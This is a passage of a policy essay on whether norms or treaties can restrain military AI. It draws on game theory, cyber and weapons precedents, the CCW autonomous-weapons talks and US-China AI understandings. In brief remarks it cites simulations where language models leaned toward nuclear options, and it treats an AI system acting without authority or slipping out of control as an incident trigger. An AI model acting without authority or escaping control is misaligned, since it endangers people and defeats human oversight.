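- T is what a state gets per period while it cheats and its rival still holds back.
- R is what each gets per period under mutual restraint.
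- P is what each gets per period when both race.
- d, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a government puts on the next period relative to the present one.

Suppose that the rival discovers cheating after k periods and then races for good. The cheater gets T for k periods and P ever after, while a state that keeps the agreement gets R throughout. Adding up each stream with its discounts, restraint is at least as good if

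R/(1 − d) ≥ T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + P × d^k/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Take R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. If T = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh is 0.48, the agreement survives up to six periods of undetected cheating. If T = 9, the right-hand side is 0.75 and the agreement survives only two. Detection must therefore be much faster when cheating brings a larger gain. It must also be faster when governments are less patient, perhaps because leaders expect to lose office soon. With d = 0.7, the agreement survives only one period of undetected cheating if T = 5, and if T = 9 even detection after one period is too late.

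*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves that two parties to a contract can both rationally comply if they are patient enough, detection is certain, and a breach leads to mutual defection. Compliance is only one possible outcome. Permanent racing is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race has no reason to hold back.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that near-real-time checks would leave a cheater perhaps only hours to gain a decisive advantage. Detection has to be accurate as well as fast. If governments respond to every apparent breach by racing permanently, one false alarm ends the agreement, much as a navigation error over London ended Anglo-German restraint in 1940. A milder response would help the agreement survive mistakes, but it would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

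### Leads that last

All of this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater after discovering the breach. If cheating creates a lead that nobody can reverse, the cheater gets some amount W, which is higher than P, for as long as the lead lasts. When W is at least as large as R, no value of d makes restraint worthwhile, because the cheater gains in the early periods and does no worse later than if it had complied. Greater patience no longer favors restraint, since a patient government also places more value on a permanent lead.

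*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this possibility in a game where states pause or advance. If a state breaks out of the agreement late, the game ends, so the other states cannot punish it.

Suppose that cheating produces such a lead only with probability q, that a lasting lead is worth 5 per period, and that otherwise the rival punishes as before. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, detection after one period keeps restraint worthwhile as long as q is below about 44 per cent. If detection takes six periods, q has to be below 6 per cent, so even a small chance of a lasting lead can break an agreement that would hold without it.

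Fear that a rival will gain a lasting lead can also cause a war before any state has one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state, A, that is close to a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival, B, that can attack first. If B waits, A obtains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A would like to signal beforehand that it will respect B's sovereignty, but once A has the advantage, B can no longer hold it to that promise. In the model, A's earlier signal affects how much A gains by exploiting its lead. Otherwise, the signal would give B no reason to wait, because A could break its promise without losing anything.

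Nobody knows whether AI will give a state a lead that rivals can't quickly close. Repeated dealings may sustain a norm if rivals can catch up within months, but otherwise the norm is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

### How norms spread and why states comply

In these games the payoffs are fixed, but norms may change what governments want. The best-known account of how this happens is a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. First, campaigners, whom they call "norm entrepreneurs", persuade a few governments to support a new rule. Support reaches a tipping point after perhaps a third of states have joined, including some that the rule needs to achieve its aim. A "norm cascade" follows, in which other governments join because they want approval or do not want to stand out. Eventually officials take the rule for granted and stop debating it.

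Their example of a cascade is the campaign against landmines. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, began to withdraw. A norm can spread widely without the states that have the largest armies, and governments that seemed to have absorbed it may reconsider when they feel threatened. A rule on frontier AI would clearly need the support of the United States and China, among others, so a cascade that left them out would achieve much less.

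Once a norm exists, states have several reasons to keep it. Reciprocity is the most direct, since a state that breaks the rule can expect retaliation in kind. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple rules such as "no gas" work best, because everyone can tell when a state has broken them. Reciprocity can also start cooperation. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends a Cold War method, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one side makes a small concession and invites the other to match it. In an assurance game this is a sensible way to raise p, since each concession gives some evidence of willingness to cooperate and a rival that exploits it gains little.

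A government that breaks a promise may also damage its reputation with third parties, making them less willing to make deals with it. The effect is weaker when the breach is secret or deniable, and other governments may decide that a state that spies will still honour its trade agreements.

Domestic law can keep a government to a rule after its leaders lose interest. A president can abandon a political declaration without the legislature, but usually needs it to repeal a statute. Getting a rule into law is often the hard part. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 128 arms control agreements to study why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. It found no statistically significant relationship between the share of signatories that failed to ratify a treaty and its number of verification mechanisms, its procedures for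 handling complaints and disputes, or whether it was bilateral or multilateral. Treaties with more verification had, if anything, slightly fewer holdouts.

This weakens a common argument for soft rules, that states will commit more readily if nobody inspects them. It does not refute the argument, because the database contains only agreements that governments concluded, and a demand for inspections may have ended other negotiations before they produced a text. States may also ratify an agreement and then not comply with it. From individual cases and earlier research, Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably matters most. The US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. In 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had never ratified.

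Unlike the other pressures, stigma can make officials reject an option before they calculate its benefits. McNamara thinks the institutions that stigmatised nuclear weapons offer a model for discouraging unethical AI practices. The comparison is weaker for AI as a whole, because people also associate it with better medicine and cleaner energy. A stigma would probably have to attach to a particular act, such as letting software launch a nuclear weapon.

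### Two experiments in cyberspace

Cyber operations are a hard test for norms because they are secret, deniable and useful. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. One is that states should not knowingly use cyber operations to damage another country's critical infrastructure. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the group's report. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

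The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia's military for NotPetya in February 2018, eight months after the attack. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid. Neither step took away anything Russia had gained. Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict, so a peacetime norm was under unusual strain. Dumbacher observes that international measures to enforce the cyber rules or hold states accountable are still pending. UN members nevertheless endorsed the norms again in 2021. The rules gave governments a common standard for criticising an attack, but little evidence suggests they stopped a state that badly wanted to carry one out. The record may understate their effect, because it would not show attacks that governments considered and dropped because of the norms.

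On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage. Nine months later, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives and government advisers who said China appeared to be keeping its word. The main evidence was a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, which found that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 per cent in two years.

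That period began well before the accord. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) followed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. It counted 262 successful network intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, read FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 active intrusions a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month since autumn 2015. But the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Intrusions dropped further shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment.

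FireEye offered three explanations for the longer decline. First, Xi was centralising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private business. Second, public reports, including FireEye's own in 2013, had exposed Chinese operations. Third, the United States had begun to put pressure on China. It indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, created the power to sanction hackers in April 2015, and signalled before Xi's visit that it was preparing sanctions on China. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's campaign against economic espionage, emphasised the indictments.

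The accord probably contributed less than the headlines suggested, though FireEye's data can't be used to separate its effect from that of the threat of sanctions, which may have been why Beijing agreed. FireEye saw mainly what happened on its customers' networks, so groups that became stealthier would look as if they had stopped. Between the accord and June 2016, the company still observed 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, and it described the remaining threat as more focused and calculated.

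It is hard to say how many of those intrusions broke the promise. In one, hackers who had broken into a European consulting firm prepared to remove files on technology used in American military projects. The accord allowed the theft if the files were for China's armed forces, but not if they were for a Chinese manufacturer. FireEye noted that it often could not tell whether an intrusion was allowed without knowing who would use the data. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same difficulty for weapons, except that here even the forbidden behaviour looks like the permitted kind.

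The apparent restraint did not last. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies and their clients, and American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose from another dispute.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a nearly pure test of whether states keep an unverified promise, because its members rely only on each other's word and voluntary exchanges of information. *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining and that the convention's procedures failed to detect the programme. Defectors exposed it, and the first senior scientist among them, Vladimir Pasechnik, left for Britain in 1989.

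If a period is one year and d is 0.9, then d^14, the value in the detection formula for 14 years of undetected cheating, is about 0.23. With R = 3 and P = 1, a state would keep the treaty only if its payoff from cheating was no more than about 3.6, slightly above the reward for mutual restraint. Most governments may well have been in that position, since biological weapons are slow, hard to control and dangerous to the side that uses them. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. The Soviet leadership evidently saw more value in the weapons, and continued to after it joined the convention.

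Distrust also played a part. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. In the assurance game, the American promise, though true, had not raised p in Moscow. Inspections might have helped both sides, but according to *Governing dual-use technologies*, the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it feared exposing proprietary information.

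Advocates of norms and advocates of inspections can both cite this case. Most members appear to have complied for decades without inspections, which supports relying on norms where states have little temptation to cheat. The exception was one of the two most powerful members, which ran the largest known programme of its kind. A high rate of compliance offers little reassurance when one violator could bring about the danger alone.

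### Nuclear and chemical taboos

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence explains much of this, because an attack on another nuclear power invites retaliation. But it does not explain why the United States refrained in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where the enemy had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued from American records that a taboo developed after Hiroshima and led officials to treat nuclear weapons as different from all other weapons.

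Officials also had practical doubts, including a shortage of suitable targets, the fear of a wider war and the precedent they would set, so the historical cases can't show how much the taboo itself mattered. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the public shared the taboo in a survey experiment published in 2017. Most American respondents approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city when told that it would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. The taboo may still restrain the officials who would have to order a strike, but the survey makes it look more like a habit that nobody has yet had a strong reason to break than a moral barrier.

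The record on chemical weapons is worse. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use, and many states joined on condition that they could reply in kind. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain held large stocks but did not use them on each other's forces. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. In most of these cases the victims could not respond in kind, which is consistent with a rule that depends on reciprocity. If stigma had been the main restraint, the victim's ability to retaliate would have mattered less.

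Syria is the hardest recent case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and international inspectors oversaw the destruction of its declared stocks. It then used chemical weapons again. *Governing dual-use technologies* reports that the convention's members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights. Inspectors could establish what had happened, but other states had to decide how to penalize Syria. Scharre and Lamberth still count the chemical and biological weapons bans among the most successful arms control agreements. They take the reasonable view that a rule can save many lives even if a few states violate it.

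The nuclear taboo is an appealing model for AI but hard to copy. It grew out of the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and anyone can see when a state breaks it, which isn't true of a rule about the software inside a nuclear command post.

### What treaties achieve on average

Individual cases can be chosen selectively, so it helps to look at many treaties together. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, applied the methods of medical evidence reviews. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine their results in a meta-analysis, which covered 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Because the studies measured different outcomes, from trade flows to child mortality, the team converted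 each result to a common statistical scale.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect on average for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Some results were the opposite of those intended. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that this could be because repressive governments sign for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences afterwards.

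Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier describes enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other authority. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This fits the repeated game, in which detection deters nobody unless it has consequences. It also weakens the case for proposals that would verify AI commitments but leave the response to a breach undecided.

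Trade treaties did well with or without formal enforcement. The review does not establish why, but a plausible reason is that trade partners can punish each other directly. A country that raises tariffs can expect tariffs in return and complaints from its own exporters. A government that jails its critics in breach of a human rights treaty faces no comparable response. AI agreements could similarly tie restraint to benefits that other members can withdraw, such as access to chips or to each other's markets.

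The security result needs the most caution. The review excluded agreements between two countries, and so left out the American–Soviet treaties that are the most relevant precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing. The effect of a treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster is also hard to measure, since the disaster may not happen with or without it. Hoffman and colleagues rated only 2 of the 82 studies as being at serious risk of bias, but even careful studies cannot control for every difference between states that join a treaty and states that stay out. States also choose which treaties carry sanctions, and they may agree to sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply. If so, adding sanctions to a less popular rule would achieve less. Poirier and Hoffman go further than this evidence allows when they write that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth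 the effort if they lack enforcement.

Two other findings are more encouraging for informal rules. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups had larger effects, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. Studies that measured effects from signature also found the largest effects. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, effects were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation itself, with its publicity and contact between officials, may change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If so, a small group of AI powers could get some of a treaty's benefit from negotiating, even if they never agree on one. But governments may also have changed course before they signed, as China apparently did before September 2015, in which case the signature would reflect a decision they had already made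 for other reasons.

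## What have states agreed on AI without a treaty?

Since 2023, governments have agreed to several statements on how armed forces should use AI, none of them legally binding. It is hard to show that these statements changed any government's conduct, because a government may sign up to what it already does. Useful evidence would be something outsiders can observe, such as an army withdrawing or redesigning a weapon, publishing a test result, or sending a warning to a rival.

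### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to review whether new systems are lawful, to have senior officials oversee high-stakes uses, to test systems throughout their service lives, to train operators not to trust them too readily, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The final text omitted the February version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

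The declaration mostly restated existing US policy. Since 2012 the Defense Department had required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it updated that directive a month before the declaration's launch. American practice is therefore poor evidence of the declaration's effect. Other governments may have had more to change. They met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups, but none appears to have announced cancelling or redesigning a weapon because of the declaration.

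The declaration's wording would make such a change hard to recognise. Critics mainly object that it does not define "responsible AI", according to Sweijs and Romansky's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024). Sweijs and Romansky argue that a norm must be adoptable, verifiable and enforceable to affect behaviour. The declaration was easy to adopt but created no way to verify or enforce compliance. They also warn of "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm to improve its reputation or get into a discussion, without changing its behaviour.

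The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a call to action there. A similar number backed a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. Neither country signed the final declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, and Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* reports that fewer than half of the countries did. The declaration's commitments on human control, a clear chain of command and risk assessment were non-binding, so fear of treaty obligations can't explain why so many governments refused to sign.

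BTW Media reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" because governments support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore the rules. That fear fits the assurance game better. If Brekelmans has described it correctly, evidence of what rivals do could bring some governments back, but the summits have no procedure for producing that evidence.

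American policy had also changed. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* traces the change to a "warrior ethos" that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, summed up in September 2025 as "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality." Two months later, the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions on military AI in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A general resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and one on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The nuclear powers say they share the principle that machines should not launch nuclear weapons, but they did not vote together on the second resolution. Governments that voted against it may have objected to the forum or to other parts of the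 text rather than to that principle.

### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to the CCW to cover particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017, and in 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because machines cannot be held to account.

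By the end of 2025, support had grown among the experts for a two-tier structure, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. States would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and restrict all the others. The experts still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

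Much of the argument was over definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal". Most states wanted to delete it, because the rules might otherwise not cover a weapon that only injures people or destroys buildings. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and attack a target, fearing that a looser definition would include guided missiles. Others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the rules too much. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to governments wanting to keep particular weapons out of a future agreement.

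The experts also looked for a phrase to describe the human role. Some states insisted on "meaningful human control", while others thought the human involvement needed depends on the circumstances. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states accepted. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought existing law already required such control, but the United States regarded it as useful guidance for complying with the law.

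The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. This was a gain for the treaty's supporters, given the earlier American position. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts, and the final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or any international law except humanitarian law. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

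Those last four words matter because, without the properties they name, every government could affirm the report's principle but few outsiders could check it. An engineer can measure how often a system misidentifies a vehicle, and an investigator can use a traceable record to find out who approved a strike.

### What each side wants

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on where, for how long, in what situations and on what scale armies may use them. Under such rules, a system that defends a ship against incoming missiles for an hour could remain legal, but one that searches a city for people who match a profile could not. The ICRC argues that existing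 law does not answer every question these weapons raise, and that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

Its main precedent is the early ban on blinding lasers. But armies had little need for them, and the ICRC itself describes autonomous weapons as already spreading fast.

Brazil, Ireland and several African states are among those that want a binding treaty to guarantee meaningful human control. The United States says humanitarian law already provides a framework, and it prefers something closer to guidelines. In September 2026, Le Poidevin of Reuters cited a senior diplomat as saying the US position had hardened over six months. Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. Two diplomats told her that the United States had formally approached at least six governments to win their backing, which one of the diplomats took as a sign that it wanted a consensus.

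The American argument is reasonable but incomplete. An army that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers breaks the law whether or not it uses software, but this general rule doesn't specify how much error a commander may accept from a system, or how long the system may search for targets on its own. Governments could set such limits in guidelines too, if they were willing to specify numbers.

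### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted in favour, 5 voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and 9 abstained. The full Assembly had adopted a resolution on the same weapons by a similar majority in December 2025, with 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions.

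The size of the majority depends on how much a government has to commit to, and an "instrument" can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the CCW's membership, which would be enough to win a vote but is far short of consensus.

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference. In a draft mandate for the conference, Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted a draft in 2027.

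*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening diplomats had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". The draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at around two o'clock on Saturday morning, but both phrases were gone by half past three. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would let it accept any negotiations.

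The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Anews reports that the experts may recommend the instrument's legal status, including that of a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold judged that Russia and the United States had obtained a process in which either can veto any later move towards binding rules.

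The new mandate is some progress on the previous one. From 2024 to 2026 the experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they are to write the instrument itself. But both mandates leave open the instrument's legal status, which divides the members most and remains unsettled after three years of work.

### Consensus and the case for norms

The CCW's members decide by consensus, which in practice means that one government out of 128 can stop a decision. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from the Geneva result that treaties on AI fail and norms are the realistic choice. Russia had used this blocking power before. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for that year's meeting only if the others restricted observers' participation.

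A fair comparison has to separate legal force from the way states decide. Both kinds of text exist under both procedures:

| | Non-binding text | Binding text |
|---|---|---|
| **Every participant must agree** | CCW guiding principles (2019); experts' report (September 2026) | CCW protocols on blinding lasers (1995) and explosive remnants of war (2003) |
| **Willing states go ahead** | Political Declaration (2023); REAIM texts | Treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) |

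The experts' report was non-binding, yet the objectors cut it heavily. Making a text non-binding therefore does not prevent a veto, and governments that dislike a rule may resist it in any form. In the bottom row, supporters could move quickly because they did not wait for everyone. The speed of the Political Declaration, which some advocates of norms cite, came partly from working as a coalition, and a treaty can have that advantage too.

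Bruun and colleagues note that supporters of an autonomous-weapons treaty could take the same route, either through the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or outside the UN altogether. At the end of 2025 most states still preferred the CCW, though some may change their minds after Geneva.

A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind the governments that voted against it in New York unless they later joined, but it might still affect what they do. The United States never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, yet its own forces have hardly used them since 1991, although Washington agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Guidelines that all the major military powers accepted would apply more widely, but September's cuts suggest they would also contain much less.

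### What armies have done meanwhile

Fighting has continued during the talks. On 1 June 2025, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked airbases deep inside Russia. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* explains that people chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack by itself if it lost contact with its operator. This feature lets a drone complete its attack when the enemy jams its radio link, so armies that face jamming have a strong reason to copy it.

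Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts nevertheless knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. This is consistent with the ICRC's statement that autonomous weapons are in use, because many of them attack missiles, vehicles or buildings. But it isn't good evidence of a working norm. Commanders may hold back because they don't yet trust the software, and some cases may have gone unconfirmed, since a drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person approved its last manoeuvre. Better evidence would be an army that had a reliable system of this kind and publicly declined to use it.

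### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time their governments had done so jointly. Neither government is known to have planned to give up that control, and neither offered to let the other inspect its command systems, so no visible change in behaviour followed. The statement is useful mainly because each side can hold the other to it. Like the wider norm, it does not cover the stages before the decision.

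Before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. China described the outcome in more general terms, referring to continued dialogue on AI and affirming that "AI must be kept under human control".

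The announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

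Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. As VOA reports, no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 promise and would cover every military decision in which AI plays a part, from drone strikes to fuel deliveries. But "involved" could mean that an officer selects the target, or only that someone switched on the system. Without a text, the two governments may understand the agreement differently, and a later administration could reasonably deny being bound by it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to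 rely on machine recommendations.

The understanding also fits poorly with American conduct elsewhere. The week Trump was in Shenzhen, his diplomats in Geneva helped remove the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from a text on autonomous weapons, or at least did not oppose the removal. The United States may prefer a bilateral understanding with its main rival to rules written by 128 states. The two leaders are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, which would be an obvious occasion to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

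### Lessons from Cold War confidence-building

Lonergan, in War on the Rocks (2026), argues that the September agreement is better judged as a confidence-building measure than as arms control, because it limits nobody's AI and includes no verification or enforcement. She uses the Cold War as a guide to what such measures can do.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how dangerous slow communication could be, and Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the next year. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine notices, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The AI declarations have no comparable record of documented use.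 It is less certain whether the messages changed what the recipient did, especially in 2016.

There is better evidence that the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 changed behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of formations, not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, and to signal their intentions. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. American officials later reported that dangerous encounters had become much rarer. They did not stop entirely, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about rights of passage.

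This success depended on conditions that are often missing with AI. Both crews could see what happened, and both wanted to survive. Navies also had professional officers who could discuss a manoeuvre without arguing about the wider rivalry.

The Vienna Document, which grew out of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, shows how such measures fail. European and North American states use it to exchange information about their armed forces and announce large exercises. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked it to ask Russia to explain its troop movements. Russia did not answer, invaded later that month, and announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces. A voluntary measure could not prevent this. But the refusal to answer was informative, and Lonergan argues more generally that a departure from agreed habits can provide early warning. She also cautions that diplomats can keep meeting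 for the sake of meeting and lose sight of any military benefit.

### Why AI is a harder case

Lonergan prefers confidence-building to arms control for AI partly because three large nuclear powers now face each other instead of two, and none of them shows much interest in new limits. She also cites the familiar problems of detection and disclosure, and points out that AI is advancing so fast that governments do not know what they would be giving up by agreeing to limits.

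The same uncertainty gives both governments a reason to talk. Each hopes to win the competition, but neither wants a war started by an AI error. Lonergan cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. She also cites a false AI-written intelligence report that is said to have nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. China also regards AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule, as well as to international security.

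A channel for AI incidents will be harder to run than a naval agreement for three reasons. Both navies know when their ships collide, but the victim of an AI-driven cyberattack may not know that AI was involved or where the attack came from. Companies operate most of the leading AI systems, so they may learn of a failure days before their governments do. And if a state honestly describes what went wrong, a rival may learn how to cause the same failure on purpose.

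Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, recommends that the dialogue begin where interests overlap most, with threats from people outside either government, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Neither side would then have to describe its own military systems. This is a sensible first step, but the incidents most likely to cause a war are those in which one government suspects the other.

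### What an incident notice would have to contain

Brookings, an American research institute, distinguishes measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that reduce the harm if one occurs. An incident notice mostly reduces harm, so it has to reach people who can act on it in time.

Nuclear safety offers a good model. In April 1986 the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Within five months states negotiated a convention on early notification. It requires governments to report details including the time, place, nature and assumed cause of an accident, the characteristics of the release and the protective measures planned, and to provide updates. The convention is binding, but two governments could copy its list without signing a treaty.

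They would first have to decide what counts as an incident. Reasonable triggers include an AI system that acts against the other country's networks or forces without authority, the loss of control over a system that could do so, and a false AI warning that led one side to raise its military readiness. If the threshold is too low, officials will stop reading the notices. If it is too high, the first notice will arrive in the middle of a crisis, from a channel that nobody has learned to use. An AI version of the nuclear list might look like this:

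| Item in the notice | What the recipient can do with it | What it costs the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place, and the networks or forces affected | Match the notice with what its own operators see | May reveal how much the sender can observe |
| Cause so far as known, and whether anyone ordered the action | Judge whether an attack is under way | An early answer may turn out to be wrong |
| Whether the system is still active and what it may do next | Protect likely targets | Reveals something about the system's abilities |
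| Technical signs, such as the addresses and code it uses | Block it | Exposes infrastructure and methods |
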